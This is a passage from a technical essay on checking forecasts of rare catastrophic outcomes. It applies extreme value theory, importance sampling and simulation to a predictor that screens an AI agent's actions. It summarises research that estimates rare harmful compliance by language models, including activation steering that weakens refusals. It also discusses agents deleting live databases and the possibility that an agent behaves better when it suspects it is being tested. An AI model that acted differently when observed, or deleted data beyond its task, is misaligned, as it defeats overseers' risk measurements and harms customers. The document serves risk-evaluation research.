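The evidence for the extreme value version is good but mixed. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, the other three versions failed tests of both occurrence and severity, with p-values near zero. The extreme value version passed the severity test at 15 millimetres (p = 0.83) but failed it at 5 and 10 millimetres, and its occurrence result at 15 millimetres was borderline (p = 0.04). These tests assume that cases are independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence against all four versions. The highest threshold was also only about the 99.5th percentile, and an event that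 happens once in 200 cases is common by the standards of a guardrail.

### Training a predictor for the tail

If ordinary training doesn't produce tail calibration, developers can try adding it to the training objective. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using wind speeds at 124 British weather stations and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. They trained a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that produces 250 possible wind speeds. When trained on the usual score, none of the three reliably gave tail-calibrated forecasts, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem.

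They then tried two additions to the objective. One was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, based on the gap between the combined curve and the diagonal. The other was a threshold-weighted score. The changes in calibration error on new data were:

| Model | Tail error with direct penalty | Overall error with direct penalty | Tail error with weighted score | Overall error with weighted score |
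|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | −65% | +187% | −45% | +14% |
| Neural network | −2% | +16% | −49% | −10% |
| Generative network | −57% | +42% | −49% | −1% |

The 187% is large because the simple model's overall calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. The weighted score gave steadier results. When Wessel and colleagues penalised errors in severity but not in occurrence, every other measure became much worse, a practical instance of the problem in the constant-factor example.

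They also trained each of the two networks 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions of the neural network had nearly identical scores and overall calibration, yet some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. A company therefore has to test the tail forecasts of the predictor it will use, and can't rely on tests of an earlier one trained in the same way.

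A cruder method is to give more weight in training to cases that turned out severe. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, tried this with British wind forecasts. The resulting model scored 26% better than a normally trained model on the windiest days. Over all days, its Brier score for whether the wind would pass the threshold was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often. The forecaster's dilemma therefore arises in training too. Training with a proper threshold-weighted score avoided the problem, though forecasts of ordinary winds became somewhat less accurate.

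### Why no score can settle the far tail

The rainfall forecasts and the 100 networks illustrate Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem from the first section, that forecasts with very different tails can get almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule. The proof takes three steps.

Let G be the true distribution of losses and F one with a heavier tail. Let M be a mixture that draws a small share λ of its outcomes from F and the rest from G. Let S(A, B) be the expected penalty for forecasting A when the outcomes come from B.

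1. Imagine that the outcomes came from M. Because the rule is proper, forecasting M would cost no more than forecasting G, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).
2. A share 1 − λ of those outcomes would come from G and a share λ from F. Splitting both sides accordingly gives (1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).
3. Since the rule is proper, S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

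S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left side is what a forecaster loses by stating M when the truth is G. The last bracket does not depend on λ, so this loss shrinks to nothing as λ does. But the tail of M stays wrong however small λ is. At a severity x, the chance of an exceedance under M, divided by the true chance, is

(1 − λ) + λ × (chance under F ÷ chance under G)

F has the heavier tail, so the ratio in brackets grows without limit as x rises.

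For example, suppose true repair times are exponential with a mean of one day, F assigns a probability of (1 + 0.3x)^(−10/3) to a repair longer than x days, and λ is one in a million. Forecasting M instead of the truth raises the expected logarithmic score by at most 0.00000013 nats per case. M's probability of a repair longer than 10 days differs from the true probability by only 0.02%, but its probability of a repair longer than 30 days is 5,000 times too high. If M were the truth and the company forecast G, it would understate the risk of a repair longer than 30 days by the same factor.

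Allen and colleagues proved that using several scoring rules together doesn't get around the problem. Their own checks of tail calibration have a related limit in practice, because it is defined at ever higher thresholds and the incidents in a finite record exceed only some of them. For example, 10,000 incidents are too few to reveal a one-in-a-million component of a distribution.

Despite the theorem, the company can still test forecasts of the probability of passing a fixed threshold. Whether a repair takes more than 10 days is a yes-or-no event, and the Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper for it, though the company may still need many years of data. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people who study extremes usually want to know something less extreme than the limiting shape of the tail, such as the loss that only one case in 1,000 exceeds, and use the limiting shape mainly to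 extrapolate to it.

### Extending the tail beyond the data

That extrapolation relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. For most standard distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. With a positive shape, the tail falls as a power of x, so enormous outcomes remain possible. With a shape of zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. With a negative shape, no excess can be larger than −σ ÷ ξ.

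In the company's records, 1% of incidents take more than a day to repair. If the scale is one day, the chance that an incident passes that threshold by a given amount depends on the shape:

| Excess over one day | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 day | 1 in 287 | 1 in 272 | 1 in 240 |
| More than 3 days | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 850 |
| More than 10 days | Impossible | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |

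The three shapes are hard to tell apart at one day. At ten days, the chance is about 0.00000045 for a shape of 0 and 0.0001 for a shape of 0.3, which is more than 200 times as high.

A modest sample can't show which is right. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ) ÷ √n, where n is the number of exceedances. After four months the company would have about 30. If its best estimate were 0.15, the 95% range would run from roughly −0.26 to 0.56. With a scale of one day, an excess of ten days would be impossible at the bottom of that range and have a chance of about 1 in 2,900 at the top. Even after ten years and 1,000 exceedances, the top of the 95% range for this probability would be about five times the bottom.

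The company can at least check the extrapolation part of the way. If there are 100 exceedances a year, a shape of 0 implies that about 1.8 of them will exceed the threshold by more than four days, and a shape of 0.3 implies about 7.2. If the company had settled on a shape of 0 and then saw five or more of these in a year, it would have good reason to doubt that shape, since that many would occur in only about 4% of years if the shape were 0, but in about 85% if it were 0.3.

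### Near misses and precursors

Traffic engineers extrapolate from near misses to crashes. One measure is the gap in time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a gap of zero means a collision. Suppose a camera at a junction records 1,000 gaps below two seconds each week, and their shortfalls from two seconds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds. The chance that a shortfall reaches the full two seconds is e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, which implies about 2.4 crashes a year. Engineers can check that figure against the junction's crash record within a few years, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

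Nuclear regulators use precursors, incidents in which part of the sequence leading to an accident takes place. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators noticed after about 20 minutes. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts now take the failures in each precursor as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Adding up these chances gives an expected number of accidents that damage a reactor core. Very few such accidents have happened, so comparing the expected and actual numbers can reveal only large errors.

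The company could do the same. Suppose its agent deletes live customer data 50 times a year, engineers have restored it every time so far, and 10 of 500 restoration tests have failed. The company should then expect 50 × 2%, or one, permanent loss a year, which matches the predictor's total. The 95% range for the failure rate puts the expected losses between about 0.5 and 1.8 a year. Getting an estimate this precise by counting actual losses would take about ten years.

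This calculation is valid only if whatever deletes the data doesn't also damage the backups. At PocketOS, one deletion removed both the data and the backups. Successful restoration tests on a healthy backup system would have provided no evidence of that danger.

### Forecasting rare language-model failures

Language models can also have near misses. A model may comply with a harmful request only once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for a small set of requests and extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set, even when no response in the small set was harmful.

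For each request with elicitation probability p, they calculate a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the line implies that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. The quantity −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and on a straight line it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten:

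| Share of requests | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, then compared these with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

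The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method did better at forecasting how often requests would pass a fixed elicitation probability. Its errors there were about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the simpler method. It also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where each case was a different instruction to the model.

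These forecasts were checked against outcomes, unlike most extrapolations of catastrophe. But the small and large sets came from the same source, and the requests didn't adapt to the model's answers as a determined attacker's would. Jones and colleagues also warn that ten scores are few and may not reach the part of the tail that matters.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a related test with 7,725 requests, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. The evaluation set contained 30% of the requests, and the other 70% stood in for deployment. The method uses the share of evaluation requests above a given level of risk to estimate the chance that at least one new request will exceed that level. The estimates matched the deployment set well, but that set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, so the test involved almost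 no extrapolation. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 would be missing from an evaluation set of this size about 79% of the time.

### Failures missing from the visible tail

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised version of their paper on predictable failures, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the error of the straight-line forecast in that situation into three parts. The first is noise from the small number of high scores. The second comes from curvature, because the forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third arises when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and it always pushes the forecast down.

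They found such underestimates with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst message was too low. In one sample, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

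If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't recover the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large part, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecasts without changing the model cut it by a factor of less than 6.

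Such training can improve forecasts by making the model fail more often, since that can make it easier to predict. In a version without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by using only training signals that would lower an input's risk, and it reduced both the worst-case risk and the forecast error. A gentler version that changed the model very little still cut the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new samples.

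However, the training set has to include the dangerous kind of input, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new examples of kinds the model had trained on. The method can make a known rare failure easier to forecast from a small sample, but it offers no assurance about a failure that nobody has thought to include.

### When the catastrophe has another cause

Extrapolation from lesser harms works when large harms have the same causes as small ones. A slow repair and a very slow repair may both result from tangled files and missing documentation. A permanent loss may instead require an attacker, a broken backup system or a command that reaches every machine at once, and we can't estimate how often those occur from the length of ordinary repairs.

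Suppose the company's ordinary repair times follow an exponential tail, and extrapolating from it gives an 11-day repair a chance of 1 in 2.2 million per incident. Suppose also that one incident in 100,000 lets in an attacker who encrypts everything, which always takes longer than 11 days to repair. The true chance of a repair that long is then about 23 times the extrapolated one. Yet a year of 10,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, and in such a year the fitted tail would seem to match the data very well.

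A small difference between test and deployment can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their worst outcomes can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. The reason is much the same as in the mixture argument.

Changes in lesser harms can also mislead. If the company adds a confirmation step for deleting single files, minor incidents might fall by half. An extrapolation would then halve the estimated rate of catastrophes, even if the attacker's chances haven't changed. Extrapolation can also overestimate the risk. A company with 50,000 customers can't lose the data of 60,000, but a fitted tail with a positive shape parameter gives that loss some probability.

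Before extrapolating, the company should therefore list the ways a catastrophe could happen and identify which lesser incidents would share each cause. Deletions that engineers reversed are evidence about permanent deletion. For an attack on the backups, the relevant near misses are failed break-ins and expired passwords that still worked, which the company would have to start recording. If a cause has no lesser form, the company can't extrapolate from lesser harms and has to study that cause directly.

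## Producing rare outcomes in simulation

Some hazards have no milder form, so there are no near misses to count. A company can still produce them in an isolated copy of its systems, where they do no damage. The company runs the same action many times with different faults, attacks and staff responses, then compares the share of runs that end in a loss with the predictor's forecast. This can test the forecast for a single action, whereas real outcomes can test forecasts only in groups because each action happens once.

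The runs have to vary everything left out of the description given to the predictor. If the description doesn't mention whether the backups work, and backups fail in 2% of the situations it fits, they should fail in 2% of the runs. If the company copies its current systems, with working backups, it will measure a lower risk than the one it asked the predictor to forecast.

### The cost of plain sampling

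The simplest method is to run the simulator n times and count the losses. If the true risk is p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 ÷ √(np)

A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 losses, which takes about 100 million runs if the risk is one in a million. At one minute per run, that is 190 years of computing on one machine, or ten weeks on 1,000 machines. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a one-in-a-billion event would take about 100 billion runs.

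A rough check takes fewer runs. If the forecast is one in a million and the company only wants to catch a tenfold understatement, a million runs are enough, just as a million real actions would be. But a million runs per action is still a lot when the agent proposes 2,740 actions a day.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by changing the simulator so that losses happen more often, then correcting for the change. Statisticians call the changed version the proposal. Each run gets a weight:

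weight = probability of the run in the original simulator ÷ its probability in the proposal

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a loss, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose an attacker breaks in during 1 run in 100,000, and a tenth of those attacks end in a permanent loss, so the risk of a permanent loss from an attack is one in a million per run. The company changes the simulator so that an attacker breaks in during 1 run in 10. In 10,000 runs, the simulator then produces about 1,000 attacks and 100 losses, each with a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, which is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would have needed 10,000 times as many runs for the same standard error.

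The danger is a second route to the same loss. Suppose the backup system is also silently broken in 1 run in 10,000, and 9% of those runs end in a loss:

| Route | Risk per run | Losses to expect in the 10,000 changed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Broken backup | 9 in a million | 0.08 |

In about 92% of attempts, the 10,000 runs contain no loss from a broken backup, and the company estimates the risk at one in a million when the true risk is ten in a million. The results still look excellent because they include 100 losses with equal weights and a small standard error. In about one attempt in 13, the runs include a loss from a broken backup, whose weight of about 1.1 raises the estimate to 112 in a million. Over many attempts the estimates average to the true risk, but a company that makes only one attempt will probably get an answer ten times too low.

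The usual rule, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* states for language models, is that the proposal must give some chance to every output the original can produce. The proposal in this example satisfies the rule, since 90% of its runs have no attack, but it still fails. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They warn that a common check, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can't detect it, because the runs that would make the weights uneven are missing from the sample.

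The remedy is to list the routes to a loss first and make each of them common in the simulation, though this helps only with routes that somebody has thought of. If the company breaks the backup system in another tenth of the runs, about 90 of those 1,000 runs end in a loss, each with a weight of 0.001. Together, these losses add the missing nine in a million to the estimate.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

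Splitting divides the path to the loss into stages without changing the simulator's probabilities. The company might define the stages by how much live data has become unavailable. It runs a batch of simulations and saves the state of each one that passes the first stage. It then starts a second batch from those saved states, with new random events, and repeats this until some runs reach a permanent loss. The company multiplies the shares of runs that passed each stage to estimate the probability of the loss.

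If there are k stages, each with probability q, and n runs at each stage, then under ideal assumptions

(relative standard error)² ≈ k × (1 − q) ÷ (q × n)

If an event requires passing through six stages in turn, each with probability 0.1, its probability is one in a million. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01), or 5,400, runs per stage. The total is 32,400 runs, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

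The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the saved states fairly represent all the ways of reaching a stage. In practice, the 5,400 runs at the second stage start from only about 540 saved states, and by the sixth stage most runs may descend from a handful of first-stage runs. The true error is then larger than the formula gives.

Splitting can also miss a route to catastrophe. An intruder with a stolen password may leave all the data available until they destroy it, so these runs have no early stage from which the company could start more runs. If each run has a nine-in-a-million chance of following this route, the first 5,400 runs have only about a 5% chance of including an example.

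Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a language model write at enormous length, which wastes computing power. They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 with the longest answers, and made small random changes to those to find more prompts with answers at least as long. Then they repeated the process with a higher length threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they used four thresholds, rising from 878 tokens (words or word fragments) to 20,000. From 3,700 answers, they estimated the probability of reaching the last threshold at about 1 in 3,000. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in 3,700.

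Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four other cases, and the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% range each time. But their prompts were strings of tokens generated with the help of a small language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. So they present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates among real users. The frequency a company gets from simulation likewise depends on the mix of situations it feeds the simulator.

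### Measuring a language model's own rare failures

Sometimes a catastrophe is rare because the agent rarely makes the choice that causes it. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that frees disk space safely a million times may delete a live database the next time, in the same situation.

Testing each request once reveals few of a model's rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the most likely word at every step, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

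To measure these probabilities with fewer answers, the researchers used importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting them to match the original. They made the unsafe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which weakened its tendency to refuse. To avoid extreme weights, they also blended the unsafe version with the original or switched back to the original partway through an answer. Where 10,000 ordinary answers were enough to check the method, it gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time.

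Some estimates were far too small to check. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for a paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. One can therefore infer little about other wordings from the estimate for one. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also limit the method.

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling at probabilities down to one in a billion. They needed events whose true probability they could calculate, so they mostly used harmless ones, such as whether a particular word appears in a short text. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, so each ordinary run helps measure how likely the word is to appear, even if it never does. For the proposal, they retrained a copy of the model to make the word more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original.

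In tests on 50-token texts from a small model, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability of words with a true probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including retraining, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient. That advantage fell to at most a factor of 11 when three words had to appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover many routes to the outcome. There may be many more routes to an agent's destructive mistake. Yang and colleagues give the deletion of important data as an example of what they want to measure, but they didn't test it.

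They also found that a standard measure of accuracy, the squared relative error, hides underestimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. By this measure, their method's biggest improvement over plain sampling seemed to be for a word whose probability it badly underestimated. They therefore measured errors in factors of ten, and a company checking a guardrail should do the same.

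All these methods have to produce failures to count them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores how to estimate the probability of failure without finding an input that causes one. The method joins the model to a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs and treats the two as one network. It starts with a probability distribution over possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an approximate distribution for the network's internal values. The last layer's distribution gives an estimate of the probability that the detector fires. In the simplest version, the approximation at every layer is a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve.

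Suppose the detector fires only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if one cause activates all 20, the probability is 1%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the method captures connections between features. In the centre's experiments, the approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

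The centre is pursuing estimates drawn from a model's internal workings mainly because a model might behave well whenever it classifies its situation as a test. Such a model might cause no failures in any simulation, but it would probably have some small chance of misclassifying a test as the real world, and an estimate of this kind could reveal that chance.

These failure rates can be used to check a consequence predictor's forecasts. If the predictor estimates a one in a million chance that the agent will delete a live database, and importance sampling gives 1 in 20,000, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. This comparison covers only what the agent does. Whether the company can then restore the database depends on the company's systems, which need a separate simulator.

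### UNSEEN and unprecedented weather

Meteorologists use a method called UNSEEN (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles) to estimate the chance of weather that nobody has recorded. Weather centres run each seasonal forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. At most one run can closely match what happened, but the others are winters that could have happened. With 25 runs for each of 40 winters, an archive holds 1,000 simulated winters. Rainfall with a 1% chance each winter has a 33% chance of appearing in the 40 real winters, but it should appear about ten times in the simulated ones.

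Before pooling the runs, researchers make three checks:

- **Independence.** Runs that start from nearly the same weather may stay alike for weeks, and 25 near-copies are worth little more than one. Researchers check that runs of the same winter are no longer correlated, and discard the early part of each forecast.
- **Stability.** A model can drift as it runs, for example by becoming steadily wetter. The distribution of rainfall should be the same however long ago the forecast began.
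- **Fidelity.** The simulated winters should resemble the real ones. Researchers draw 40 winters at random from the pool, thousands of times, and check that the average, spread and skewness of the real record fall within the range of these draws.

The fidelity check is weakest for rare events. Forty real winters can show that a model is generally too wet, but they contain almost no evidence about rain that falls once in 1,000 years.

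A company could apply the same checks to 1,000 simulated copies of its systems, each running for a week. If all the copies start from one snapshot with a broken backup, they share the fault and fail the independence check. If nobody in the simulation deletes old logs, the disks fill and later days become more dangerous than earlier ones, so the copies fail the stability check. To check fidelity, the company can compare simulated repair times with those of its 10,000 real incidents a year.

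Researchers can also use a simulator to search for a disaster directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their weather model produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. This kind of search doesn't estimate a disaster's probability, but it can find routes to disaster that an importance-sampling proposal should include.

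### Withholding the strongest cases

AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so they could supply very large ensembles. Those ensembles are useful only if the models can produce extremes beyond those in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. A gray swan is an extreme that is physically possible but missing from the record.

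They trained the model on different versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on 20 storms of roughly Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023:

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but no strong storms | About the same |
| The 25% with strong tropical storms (Categories 3 to 5) | Far too weak |
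| Strong storms in one ocean region only | In between, for storms in that region |

The second row controls for the smaller amount of data, which could otherwise explain the failure in the third row. Sun and colleagues also trained five models on each version of the data, 25 in all, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single training run.

When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, the models trained without strong tropical storms predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts realistically reached the strength of the real storms, and nothing in the output indicated that anything was wrong. Yet their scores for global weather and for weaker storms were about as good as those of the other models.

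Training on storms from elsewhere helped the models only when the same mechanism drove those storms. Models trained without strong storms in the western Pacific could still forecast some there, apparently by learning from storms in other oceans. On 3 of the 13 test storms in that region, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, because a different mechanism drives them.

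In April 2024, Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The most that the training data of current AI weather models contained for the area was 33. Two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that similar storms elsewhere in the training data had brought as much rain as fell on Dubai, or more. When they retrained GraphCast with the rain in those storms capped at 30 millimetres, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30. This suggests that GraphCast had learned from the other storms, though the cap may also have taught it a false rule that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres.

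Training on severe cases isn't always enough either. For five storms with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because the models tend to smooth out fine detail, which lowers the predicted peaks.

### Later results on records

Comparisons of AI and physics-based models on record-breaking weather seem to conflict. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the main European physics-based forecast consistently beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models. Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that for heat, AI models that give probabilities clearly beat the European physics-based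 ensemble, including on records, in every region and at every forecast length studied. The AI models also missed fewer records and were better calibrated in the tail.

Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier findings to comparisons between single-value forecasts that represent different things. One model may give the average of the possible temperatures, which rarely breaks a record, while another gives a single realistic possibility. This is a good reason to compare probabilities instead, as a test of a consequence predictor already does.

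*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, located the storm more accurately than the European ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak for the first several days of the forecast. All 178 cases were real cyclones, so the test couldn't show whether the models also predict cyclones that never form.

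None of these later comparisons excluded the strongest cases from the models' training data. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another, so a model that predicts local records well may still fail on an event stronger than any it was trained on.

### The same test for a consequence predictor

The company can copy this design with its simulator. It should withhold one route to a permanent loss from the training data and keep the others. If it removed every permanent loss, a predictor that gives yes-or-no probabilities would learn that losses never happen, and its failure to predict them would prove nothing.

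Suppose the withheld route is the one from the PocketOS incident, where deleting a database also deletes the backups because both are on the same storage volume. The company has to remove every training run with shared storage, including the harmless ones. If it removed only the runs that ended in data loss, the predictor would learn from the rest that shared storage is safe.

It then trains four versions of the predictor, each several times, and tests them on 1,000 new actions that affect databases with shared storage. Running each action 20 times in the simulator produces about 100 losses, so the simulated risk is 1 in 200. The results might look like this:

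| Training data | Mean forecast | Guardrail with a 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1 in 220 | Blocks |
| As many runs removed at random, but none with shared storage | 1 in 230 | Blocks |
| No runs with shared storage | 1 in 40,000 | Releases |
| Shared storage on file servers but not on databases | 1 in 600 | Blocks |

With these invented figures, the predictor can apply what it learned about file servers to databases, but it can't infer the danger from general knowledge of storage. The company should then distrust low forecasts for any kind of system absent from the training data, however good the predictor's overall score. A better result in the third row would be encouraging, but only for hazards about as unfamiliar as this one, so the company should repeat the test with several routes.

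A language model may have been trained on descriptions of the hazard before the company's own training begins, which complicates the test. Reports of the PocketOS incident are public, so removing simulated runs doesn't remove what the model may have learned from those reports. The company can invent a storage product with an unusual deletion rule that no document describes, or train a smaller model from scratch. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, since each of the 25 weather models took about a week on four powerful processors.

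### The simulator's own error

More runs give the company a more precise estimate of the risk in the simulator, which may differ from the real risk. If the engineers who built the simulator didn't know that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, no simulated deletion will do so. Suppose the predictor learned from the same incident reports that the engineers used, and it forecasts a risk of 1 in a million when the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The rate over 100 million simulated runs could still match the forecast to within 10%, because the predictor and the simulator are missing the same information.

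Weather research has a well-documented case of shared error. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. According to Chalumeau and colleagues, ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. A model that matches ERA5 perfectly therefore predicts winds that are too weak, and a model whose winds seem too strong by comparison may be right. Even after further training on more detailed data, the AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5 in strength.

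Independent data can help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecast storm strength better than a specialised regional model, despite using a much coarser grid. A company could similarly build its simulator from system documentation and engineers' knowledge if the predictor learned mainly from incident reports. It could also withhold some real incidents from both the simulator's builders and the predictor, then check whether the simulator can reproduce them.

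Splitting also lets the company check the simulator against reality, because the early stages of a loss happen often. If each of six stages is twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, the true risk is 64 times the simulated one. Among a million real actions a year, about 100,000 should pass the first stage, 10,000 the second, 1,000 the third and 100 the fourth, so a doubling at any of these would be obvious within a year. Only about ten actions a year should pass the fifth stage and one the sixth, so errors there would take longer to find. Comparing the stages also can't reveal a route to a loss that skips them.

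The agent may be a source of error too. The Alignment Research Center warns that an intelligent system may deliberately avoid catastrophic behaviour when it suspects it is in training. If an agent can tell the copy from the real company, for instance because no customer ever replies to its messages, it may fail less often in the copy. The company can give the agent the same routine tasks in both settings and compare what it does. A difference would show that the simulated frequency is unreliable, but an agent that behaves the same on routine tasks might still act differently when the stakes are high.

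## Testing forecasts on actions an agent has selected

An agent that prefers actions that look safe will tend to choose those whose harm the predictor underestimates, without intending to. The predictor's forecasts can then be badly wrong on the actions the agent takes even if they are accurate on average.

### The lowest of many forecasts

Suppose the agent could do a job in 1,000 ways, all with the same true risk, and the forecasts differ only because of independent errors. On a natural-log scale, the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one. Each forecast is therefore as likely to be too high as too low, and an error of one standard deviation makes it 2.7 times too high or too low. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the middle, so the lowest forecast is typically too low by a factor of e^3.24, or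 about 25.

| Equally risky alternatives | Typical understatement in the lowest forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 times |
| 100 | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 25 times |
| 1,000,000 | 130 times |

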